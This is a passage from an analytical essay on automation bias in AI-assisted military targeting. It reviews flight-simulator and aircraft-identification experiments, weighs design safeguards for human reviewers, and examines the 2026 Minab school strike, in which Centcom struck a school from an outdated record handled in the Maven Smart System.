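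A target can also go unchecked because each person relies on someone else to check it. An analyst may pass a doubtful target expecting the commander to check it, and the commander may approve it assuming the analyst already did. Dorsey describes a similar assumption about decision aids in general, that their errors hardly matter because human oversight will correct them.

Records could show whether people exercise judgement at the earlier stages. The most useful record would be the number of targets people rejected at each stage. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 targets from a tool that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and reject 10 of them. Even if every rejection was correct, 90 of the 100 wrong targets got through. Investigators also need an independent estimate of the tool's error rate, because a low rejection rate may simply mean that the tool is very accurate.

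Logs should record who opened which piece of evidence and for how long, which sources came from outside the tool, and what threshold the software was using that day. Written reasons for refusals would show whether people used their authority, and their later assignments might show whether refusing hurt their careers. To test the whole approval process directly, an army could run exercises that mix known false targets into those sent for review and count how many the reviewers catch.

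None of this is public for either army, and some of it may not exist. Asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US Department of War said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026). An army that can't tell whether it used AI in a strike can hardly show how carefully anyone checked the AI's recommendation. In November 2026, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out, in *Questions for Congress*, what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Israel should be better placed to answer such questions, because its procedures require an analyst to examine each target and an officer to approve it, and both steps should leave a record.

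## How people treat machine advice, and designs that help them disagree

An officer may have time, outside information and the authority to refuse, and still approve a strike on a bread truck because the software marked it as a launcher. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it takes two forms. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as this officer does. An error of omission is missing something because the tool did not flag it, as when an analyst overlooks a real launcher that the software left unmarked.

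People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's good advice in favour of their own worse judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A design therefore has to make officers disagree mainly when the tool is wrong, not just more often.

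### The flight-simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias in the 1990s with a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. The student had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right.

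The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, all plainly visible on the screen. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of those six on average, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and a look at the map or gauges would have exposed each mistake. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

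These students estimated that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was about 94 per cent. They underrated it and still followed its mistakes, which suggests that a general warning that software can be wrong will do little to protect an officer.

Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it, because the aid was right about most events. But this average counts every event equally, and in a targeting cell, five more correct detections may not make up for one strike on a family.

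### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, moved the question to a military task and tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds. In most of these, a "team member" recommended an answer after participants had given their own, and they could then change theirs or keep it. The experimenters varied whether the team member was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was right.

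Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for people who knew a little more, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that novices tend to distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge come closest to the right balance.

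Their measure, the switching rate, doesn't fully support that conclusion. It counts someone who uses the advice well, by changing a wrong answer to a right one, the same as someone who is misled. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given them 2.5. People who are practically guessing have no good reason to prefer their own answer, so some of the switching was probably sensible.

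### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. This time they did count errors, but only in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent, counting rounds in which the advice was right. For only the rounds with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences gives rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

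The real gap between cadets and the public may be wider. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. Cadets could therefore be misled more often, since they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 per cent. If those scores carried over to the easier rounds and half the advice was wrong, cadets who started with the right answer gave it up about one time in ten when the advice was wrong, compared with about one time in three for the public.

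The cadets also responded more to evidence about the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it hadn't. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (The article's tables give higher overall switching rates than its text, but the cadets switch less in both.)

Military training may explain these differences, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that it does. The cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were much more familiar. All the cadets came from one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public sample.

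Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and infer that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. Their own numbers give reason to doubt this, because the count seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice, and keeping a right answer when the software agrees with it isn't distrust. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, there should have been about 524 easier rounds with an AI adviser. The count covers 516, which is nearly all of them.

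### From students to officers

The cadets did better than the public, but training doesn't remove the problem. Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in a companion study at NASA with two-person crews of real pilots. An officer with years of experience watching drone video will probably be better than a student at seeing that a box contains a tractor. That experience helps less in catching a wrong radio match, which leaves no trace in the video.

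Other differences suggest that the experiments understate the problem in a headquarters. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, while a tool that an army fields should be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the easier aircraft rounds and in the simulator, the evidence that would expose the mistake was always on the screen, but an officer who reviews a target may have to look for it.

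Officers may check machine advice more or less carefully than the students in experiments, whose mistakes killed no one. An officer who knows that people will die may be more careful, but exhaustion, fear and time pressure may make careful checking harder.

None of these experiments included an institution that tells people how much to trust the tool. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an army instructs its staff through its procedures to accept a certain error rate, the fault lies with senior decisions and not with the operator's psychology. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they judge that early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, training individual officers to be more sceptical would have changed little.

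The experiments are good evidence that ordinary people, students and pilots make these errors, even after a warning. The percentages depend too much on the task to estimate how often an officer using Maven would make one.

### What a reviewer can catch

An example with invented numbers shows how much the quality of review matters. Suppose a tool nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors leaves 20 wrong targets on the list, while one who catches 20 per cent using the same software leaves 80, four times as many.

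The share of wrong targets a reviewer catches means little without the number of right ones the reviewer rejects. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, a reviewer who rejects half at random will, on average, stop 50 wrong targets but also reject 450 of the 900 right ones. The remaining list is still 10 per cent wrong, so the review has not made it more accurate.

Being careful only helps when the reviewer can see evidence of the mistake. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors are visible in the imagery, such as a tractor labelled as a launcher. The other 40 come from a faulty record that both the tool and the reviewer use, such as a table that assigns a bakery's radio call sign to a rocket unit. A reviewer who looks up the call sign finds the same wrong entry and concludes that the tool was right. The catch rate for such errors is close to zero, however careful the reviewer is.

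| Review | Visible errors left (of 60) | Shared-record errors left (of 40) | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careless reviewer (catches 20% of visible errors) | 48 | 40 | 88 |
| One careful reviewer (catches 80%) | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| Two careful reviewers, same record | 2.4 | 40 | about 42 |
| Two careful reviewers, the second with separate sources | 2.4 | 8 | about 10 |

The last two rows assume that each reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors their own sources can reveal, and that the second reviewer works as hard as they would alone. A second reviewer who uses the same record removes about ten errors, while one with separate sources removes about 42.

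The model also doesn't cover errors of omission. The 1,000 don't include launchers that the tool never nominated, and the entries don't show evidence that the tool left out, so reviewing the list more carefully cannot reveal either.

### Showing confidence and the age of the data

A designer can print a confidence score next to each recommendation. This might help, since the cadets relied more on an adviser that had been through more testing. But that was information about the adviser's general record, and a score for a single case is harder to interpret.

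Many image classifiers produce their scores with a function called softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs into one number for each type of object it was trained to recognise, with the numbers adding up to 1. A network trained only on launchers, tanks and lorries therefore divides the whole 100 per cent among those three, even when the camera is pointing at a cement mixer. The score also reflects only what the software takes into account, so a 93 per cent score for a lorry doesn't indicate who is driving it. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* makes the general point that no algorithm can allow for every condition it will meet, so some of its suggestions will mislead.

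The age of the data is simpler and probably more useful to show. "Call sign linked to rocket unit, last confirmed 14 months ago" gives the officer something specific to recheck. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a guide to the limits of such tools, includes how often the data are updated among the questions commanders should ask. The main difficulty is technical, because software that merges five reports into one track has to keep the date of each, and the display has to show the date that matters. A drone picture may be ten seconds old while the record used to interpret it is years old, and a single "last updated" label would show only the picture's age.

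Neither the simulator nor the aircraft experiments tested such displays, so the case for them rests on reasoning. They are still cheap enough to be worth having, as long as nobody treats them as a substitute for checking.

### Explanations, and reasons against

When software explains why it recommends a target, an officer can better decide what to check. But Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can make misplaced trust more likely when they are too simple or take too much effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made people engage with the output and verify it independently.

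An explanation that gives only the reasons for a recommendation will look convincing whether the recommendation is right or wrong. "Enemy call sign, moving at night, 3 kilometres from a known launch site" may accurately summarise the file on a truck carrying bread. An officer who reads it becomes more confident but no better at telling launchers from civilian trucks. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers would have to compare how often people accept right and wrong recommendations, with and without it. If acceptance of both rises by the same amount, the explanation has only made people more willing to accept recommendations, whether or not they are right.

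A designer could instead require the software to present the best case against its own recommendation. For the truck, this might read: "Radio fix accurate to 400 metres; two other vehicles in that area; truck stopped at three shops this morning." Each item gives the officer a reason to look again. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, has a similar programme for analysts called REASON. Probasco and colleagues say it aims to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions to improve them.

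Objections take time to read, and most recommendations from a good tool will be right. If the software lists three weak objections to every target, officers will soon stop reading them. A designer could show only objections above some level of seriousness, but that adds another hidden threshold. The software also cannot base objections on evidence it doesn't have. If it relies on the wrong call-sign table, its list will omit the only objection that matters.

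### Asking for the human's judgement first

An officer could also look at the evidence and record a view before the software shows its recommendation. Any disagreement would then be visible, and the officer would have to give up a stated opinion to follow the machine.

In both aircraft experiments, every participant answered before seeing the advice, so the results can't show what difference the order makes. Answering first may help people reject wrong advice, judging by a rough comparison with Skitka's simulator experiment. The students in the simulator received the aid's instructions before responding and followed 65 per cent of the wrong ones, while the young adults in the aircraft test answered first and followed about 18 per cent of the wrong advice. But the students were also steering with a joystick, and the two tasks have little else in common, so most of the gap may have nothing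 to do with the order. A simple direct test would give half the participants the advice before they answer and the other half afterwards.

Asking officers for their own judgement before they see the software's is practical only for a short list, or for a random sample of a long one. Armies bought these tools because people cannot look at everything, and nobody can form an independent view of 1,000 vehicles before finding out which 20 the software picked. An officer who has already committed to a wrong answer may also defend it against good advice.

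### Prompts, training and forced pauses

Skitka's second experiment tested several inexpensive remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Skitka also varied whether the word "Verify" appeared with each of the aid's instructions. Some students were told they could check the instructions against the gauges and map, and others were told they must. A third group learned about automation bias and how to avoid it.

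The prompt made no difference. Students ordered to verify made an average of 3.31 commission errors out of six, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 in the group that was merely allowed to check. Teaching people about automation bias lowered the average to 2.59, but they still followed more than four in ten of the wrong instructions. Nothing the experimenters tried reduced errors of omission.

An army should expect very little from adding a "verify before approving" banner or a line in its regulations. Training is cheap and worth doing, but it helps people only with the advice they receive and does nothing about what the tool leaves out.

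A forced pause is a stronger measure than a banner because the approve button stays inactive for a set time, so the officer gains nothing by rushing. Skitka's experiments didn't include one. Pausing for 30 seconds on each of 1,000 targets would take one person more than eight hours, and the officer might spend each pause watching the countdown. The delay could also be deadly for a unit under fire. Such a unit would need a way to skip it, and people who can skip a delay tend to do so. Requiring the officer to take a particular action, such as opening the original radio report, would probably achieve more than a pause.

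### Planted errors and unprompted searches

An army can measure how well its reviewers check targets by mixing known false ones into their queue and counting how many they catch. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people check less when a tool is almost always right, so meeting a false target every hour might also keep reviewers alert.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes many planted targets. If the reviewer catches 4 out of 20, the best estimate is 20 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent. Catching 40 out of 200 narrows the range to about 15 to 26 per cent, but each planted target takes the reviewer as long as a real nomination.

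Putting false targets into a system that can send fire orders to artillery is also dangerous, because the mechanism that removes approved fakes before they reach a gun could fail. Planting errors in exercises or in recordings of past operations avoids this risk, but people who know they are in an exercise may be more careful than usual. The test also covers only the kinds of error its designers thought of, so planting mislabelled tractors doesn't show how reviewers handle wrong call signs.

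Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff argue in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* that the only way to deal with missed detections is for analysts to spot-check the sensor feeds without cues from the AI. The analysts would then add whatever the software had missed to its training data. This work is slow and dull, and most of the footage will show nothing, so a busy headquarters will be tempted to drop it first. The same method could reveal civilians or protected buildings that the software hadn't marked, if analysts are told to look for them.

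### A second reviewer

Requiring two signatures is the traditional safeguard for serious decisions, but in Skitka's cockpit experiment, pairs of students made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. The second student watched the same screen as the first and also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Most second reviewers in a headquarters also have other work to do.

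Part of the explanation may be social, since someone who knows that a colleague will also check a target has an excuse to look less carefully. Skitka points to earlier research in which people made less effort in groups, including one study where groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when spotting flashes on a screen.

The result is stronger evidence against a second signature from someone viewing the same screen than against an independent check. In the invented model, a second reviewer with separate sources cut the remaining errors from 52 to about 10. That reviewer would need access to something the tool never used, such as a patrol that can see the road, and should reach a verdict before learning the first reviewer's. This measure needs the most resources, because it takes up people, sensors and time that a headquarters could use to find more targets, but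 it is the only one in this group that addresses a faulty shared record. It therefore makes sense to reserve it for strikes in which a mistake would kill many people.

### Logs of refusals

A log of refusals can show investigators whether officers use their power to refuse, but it may not make anyone more careful. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulators with computerised cockpits and made some of them more accountable for their performance. The added accountability did not significantly change how well the pilots did. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. That finding came from a later analysis of the data, and it may mean only that careful people also tend to feel responsible.

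When Mosier and colleagues asked the pilots to describe their decisions, the pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared. They recalled what they would have expected to see if the automation had been right. An officer who writes a report after a strike could honestly describe evidence that was never there, so an automatic record of what was on the screen is worth more than the officer's later statement.

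Storage costs little. An army could also require a written reason for a random sample of approvals, so that commanders don't approve advice just to avoid paperwork.

### Varying the checks with confidence and risk

All of these measures take time, so an army has to choose where to use them. Lowrance and colleagues at the US Army War College propose automating that choice. They expect a major war to produce thousands of targets a day. If people had to recheck every detection, targets would wait in a queue and might move or open fire in the meantime.

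Their controller takes two numbers, each from 0 to 100. One is the AI's confidence in the target. The other is the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. From these it determines which of three procedures a target follows:

- With maximum human involvement, a person must verify the output of each stage, including the detection, the choice of weapon and the check for danger to civilians and friendly troops.
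- With minimum involvement, software handles all of those stages and a person only validates and authorises the strike at the end.
- With moderate involvement, the software also runs the stages, but a person steps in if the confidence or the risk assessment misses a strict threshold.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two categories so that small changes don't cause sudden jumps. In the paper's example, a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high, and a risk tolerance of 33 as half low and half moderate. That makes four combinations, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A rule gives each combination a value, where 1 means maximum involvement, 0.5 moderate and 0 minimum. Suppose the rules set moderate confidence with low tolerance at 1, high confidence with moderate tolerance at 0, and the other two combinations at 0.5. The weighted average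 is 0.5, which falls in the moderate range of 0.25 to 0.75, so the target gets moderate involvement.

If the commander now turns the dial up to 66, the four combinations pair moderate or high confidence with moderate or high tolerance. If moderate with moderate is worth 0.5 and the other three are worth 0, the average is 0.125, and the target moves to minimum involvement. The evidence about the truck has not changed, but people will no longer check the stages before the final approval.

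This can be reasonable. A commander whose troops are about to be overrun in open country has good reason to accept more mistakes than one fighting in a city, and the dial makes that choice explicit. It also directs limited attention to the doubtful cases, where a second look is most likely to help. Because a person must still authorise every strike, the system remains a decision aid.

The controller relies on the AI's confidence, which is a weakness because the AI can be confident and wrong. A low score brings a person in, but a confident mistake gets the fewest checks before it reaches an officer who has mainly the software's own work to go on. The students in Skitka's study followed most of the wrong instructions even with accurate gauges in front of them, and this officer may have less to check against. Because a single dial covers risk to both soldiers and civilians, a commander who turns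 it up to protect soldiers also weakens the checks that protect civilians. The designers could avoid this by adding a separate input for civilian harm, which the controller has room for.

Lowrance and colleagues propose a design and suggest experiments to find out how it would perform. They say a later version could learn how many checks to require, using a reward or penalty based on whether a human had to correct its earlier decisions. This would work only if the humans were really checking. If they accepted everything, the software would learn from the lack of corrections to require fewer checks, even if its decisions were wrong.

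## The Minab school strike

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. US Central Command (Centcom) had the site on its target list as a naval facility. Several groups of people handled the target before launch and did much of their work in the Maven Smart System. The strike therefore tests what humans in the loop can do when a decision aid contains a false record.

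The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. It builds on a Bloomberg report published there in June, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. The Pentagon has not released its internal inquiry report, so nearly everything known about what happened inside Centcom comes from unnamed officials and others who spoke to reporters. The physical evidence is firmer, because anyone can buy satellite images of the site, and NPR (2026) reported that video and photographs from Iranian state media pointed to Tomahawk missiles.

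### The death toll

| Who gives the figure | Children | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, relayed by DeCamp | 120 | 156 |
| Los Angeles Times, September | At least 123 | More than 150 |
| Los Angeles Times, June | About 120 | Nearly 200 |
| Iranian state media, relayed by Cohen | 168 | 182 |
| Iranian officials, relayed by Stewart and Zengerle | Not separated | More than 175 |

The most detailed count is the prosecutor's, which *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives in full: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The counts may differ partly because they cover different groups. Iranian state media give 168 as the number of children, while The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026) gives "up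 to 168" as the total. Every source that counts children separately puts the number at about 120 or more, which by Bloomberg's reckoning makes this the deadliest American targeting error for children this century.

### A school filed as a naval base

The school stands on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Builders appear to have finished the separating walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

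The Jerusalem Post, citing the New York Times, reports that Centcom produced its coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the school building as a military target. The missiles apparently hit what Centcom had aimed them at. Admiral Cooper said in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, Reuters, 2026). An active base would explain why his forces attacked the area, but not why they aimed at a building with its own entrance and a football pitch.

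In 2019 one American analyst recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the US uses to develop targets. According to the June article, others reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff often enter its data by hand. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine still treats MIDB as the national source for target lists and for no-strike lists, which name the places forces must not attack. A building that MIDB lists as a naval facility is unlikely to be on the no-strike list. A planner who compared the two lists would probably have found no conflict, because both draw on the same record.

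Better software could have fixed this link cheaply and without AI. Connecting the analyst's tool to MIDB would have shown the remark to anyone who opened the record. Letting the analyst suspend the entry until somebody answered the remark could also have fixed it. The New York Times reported, according to the Los Angeles Times, that targeting staff were using seven-year-old imagery. That would date it to about 2019, after the paint and the football pitch had appeared. If so, someone who looked carefully at the old image and asked what the building was could have caught the mistake without newer pictures.

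### A list finished in a hurry

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Analysts rushed to update thousands of records before the bombing started, but they had far too little time. When the US updated several thousand outdated targets in North Korea from 2017, the work took more than a year.

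The analysts had to choose which records to update first. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian report that relays a July CNN investigation, reports that they began with mobile targets and the sites that most threatened American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. Fixed sites came later, and many were never updated. This order made sense for protecting American crews, but it did not account for the danger to civilians. A building's coordinates stay correct for decades while the people inside change, so an old record of a fixed site can look usable and lead to a strike on a school.

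Image-comparison software could have helped, since it can find differences such as a new wall, a new entrance and a painted yard by comparing a 2013 picture with a recent one. Preparing lists of proposed targets took hours in earlier wars, and according to the September investigation, Maven had already cut much of that work to several minutes. But planners evidently did not use enough of the saved time to check this site. A better tool or analyst would not have changed the deadline or the size of the assault, which were decisions for the administration and senior commanders.

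### Warnings that commanders overrode

CNN's July investigation described a more direct failure. Three people familiar with the process told the network that the target-development system carried warnings about records that were years old and needed rechecking. A senior officer had to approve any target based on such records before it could go on the strike list. Senior commanders gave that approval anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

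If the sources are right, the existing warning system worked and someone with the authority to act on it chose not to, so a better warning system alone might not have saved the school. This is also a reason not to rely on displays that show the age of the data.

One reason may be that age warnings are too general. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets rest on records more than ten years old. Heeding every warning would remove 40 per cent of the targets from the opening strike, but a commander who overrode them all would not find out which of the 400 was a school. A warning that a public map shows a school at the target's coordinates might appear on only five targets, and a commander could hold those back with little effect on the strike. These numbers are invented, but CNN's sources said that the information on many of the listed targets was more than ten years old.

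Under doctrine, commanders can also have targets vetted, an optional step in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". The June article reports that Centcom vetted targets before the war, so either this site wasn't vetted or the vetting didn't reveal that it was a school.

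### The missing civilian-protection review

After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. Defense Secretary Hegseth then cut staff across several of these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that officials later refilled a few posts.

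Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials involved in the inquiry attribute this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the group out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The September investigation leaves open whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

A civilian-protection specialist is the person who could most plausibly have stopped the strike. Such a specialist asks who lives, works or studies at a site, while a targeting officer asks whether it matches its military description. To find out, the specialist would check recent images and local maps. Images from December 2025 showed dozens of people who appeared to be playing in the schoolyard. But a specialist who relied only on the official no-strike list might also have missed the school.

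The cuts also made a thorough review impossible at the scale of the opening attack. If checking a site takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 sites takes 167 hours, which is more than four 40-hour weeks for one adviser or about 17 hours each for ten.

### Whether Maven chose the school

Coverage of the strike gives two impressions of Maven's role. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets, which could suggest that the software found the school. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list, which suggests that people had listed the school beforehand.

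The September investigation resolves most of this conflict. The site was already misclassified when it went into Maven with other potential targets, and it later "emerged" as one of the recommended targets for the first day. The misclassification therefore came from the older record. In none of these accounts did Maven's image recognition discover the site or first identify it as military.

It remains unclear who or what moved the site from the pool of candidates to the first-day recommendations. An algorithm may have ranked it highly, or planners may have picked it while using Maven as their workspace. The Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list of priorities, so a sound ranking method could have put one of its supposed facilities near the top. In that case the error would lie in the data, and a better ranking formula would not have helped.

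Maven contributed to the error in another way. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag stale or conflicting intelligence. The officials did not know why personnel expected this. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users often work from assumptions that differ from the contract. If staff believed that Maven checked for old data, they would have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was current.

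This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which warnings did exist. The warnings may have appeared in the target-development system but not carried over into Maven. Or senior commanders may have seen them and cleared the targets before other staff looked. Neither explanation has direct confirmation, and the Pentagon could settle the matter by publishing the system's logs.

The misunderstanding would have been easy to correct. Each target's entry could have included the line "age of source records not checked." Telling people to be careful had little effect in Skitka's experiments, but here staff were wrong about what the tool did, and information can correct that. The people Palantir had in Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, some of them former senior officers, could also have explained its limits. Knowing that Maven had not checked the record would still have helped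 only if someone then checked it.

### Many reviewers, one label

Targets for American strikes traditionally pass through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The Pentagon has not disclosed what each of them saw in this case or how long they spent on it. But if they all worked from the same false record, more reviewers would have done little to catch the error. A lawyer told that the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, for instance, would probably have called it a lawful target.

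The strike needed a reviewer who had a recent image and could put the target on hold, perhaps for only a few minutes. Once the crew had the coordinates, a better guidance system or a more attentive operator probably would not have saved the school, because the missile was going where Centcom intended.

### The inquiry and the official replies

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times. Cooper ordered an inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it. The general submitted a report in April, and Centcom has held it since.

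The military also skipped a step it normally takes after a notable strike. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported for CNN in July that analysts had completed the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, but nobody had ordered the third, a full review of the relevant intelligence. A US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review, while one of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead together. Centcom also restricted investigators' interview findings to a handful of officers, although American forces were still striking Iran and could have used the lessons.

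The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article from October, reports that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the Pentagon's report on the strike until after the elections of 3 November. The elections passed without its release. The Atlantic reported later that month that officials had still not given the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions to force disclosure. A resolution to impeach Hegseth, which also cited his cuts to civilian protection, failed on 10 November when the House voted 211 to 204 to send it to a committee, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*.

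Publicly, the Pentagon says only that the incident remains under investigation. The White House says the same and adds that "the United States does not target civilians", which doesn't address the charge that the military failed to find out who was there. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but said he doubted that anyone would ever establish what had happened.

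Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This account fits what is known about the false record, but leaves open whether the company should have made it clearer to users what Maven did not check.

In September, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), published twelve days after the strike, had called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN finding is not a criminal conviction. Iran says it has begun legal proceedings in the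 United States and four European countries, according to *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack*, an article in the pro-Hezbollah outlet Al-Ahed News.

### The check Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. It looks for anything that would disqualify the target and for contradictions that human reviewers may have missed. This description comes from one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies but gave no figures for errors found, errors missed or false alarms.

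Palantir has not publicly explained how the check works. For the Minab site, a useful version would have taken the claim that the building was a naval facility and searched for later information about the same coordinates, such as the 2019 remark, newer satellite images and public maps. When it found a playground or the name of a school, it would have shown the contradiction to a person and left the decision to that person. The Pentagon announced a similar effort in June, shortly after experts suggested automatic comparisons with sites such as Google Maps.

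The check's effectiveness depends largely on which sources it can search. If it searches only the official record and documents derived from it, it will find a consistent description of a naval facility and flag no problem. It could also miss the analyst's remark, as the planners did. Public maps would help identify a school that operates openly, but would help less with a new clinic in a private house or a family sheltering in a warehouse.

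The check also creates a new risk that staff will trust a target because it comes back without a warning, even when it has an error the check cannot detect. Before the strike, some staff wrongly believed that Maven looked for stale and conflicting intelligence, and they have more reason to trust its results now that this is partly true. The Pentagon could measure this risk by running the check on the target list as it stood on 27 February, with the data available then, and having people examine a sample of the targets it passed.

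Commanders might also have overridden a warning about the school, since CNN reported that they were already overriding warnings to save time. Centcom could require that a target with an unresolved contradiction stay off the strike list until someone outside the planning team has reviewed recent evidence and recorded a reason for clearing it. That would delay some valid strikes, and a commander facing an imminent missile launch might need an exception, but the Minab strike could have waited because the target was a fixed building that had been on file for more than a decade.

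## The arguments for leaving the choice to humans

At Minab, people approved the target and the missiles still hit a school, so a human in the loop doesn't guarantee a good decision. The arguments for keeping a human there concern judgement, responsibility, dignity and restraint. Philosophers and lawyers developed most of them to oppose autonomous weapons. Each argument supports a decision aid only if the person using the aid can do what the argument depends on.

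### Judgement

The argument from judgement has three premises:

1. Before an attack, somebody must tell fighters from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and take precautions to reduce that harm.
2. All of these tasks depend on circumstances that nobody can list in advance.
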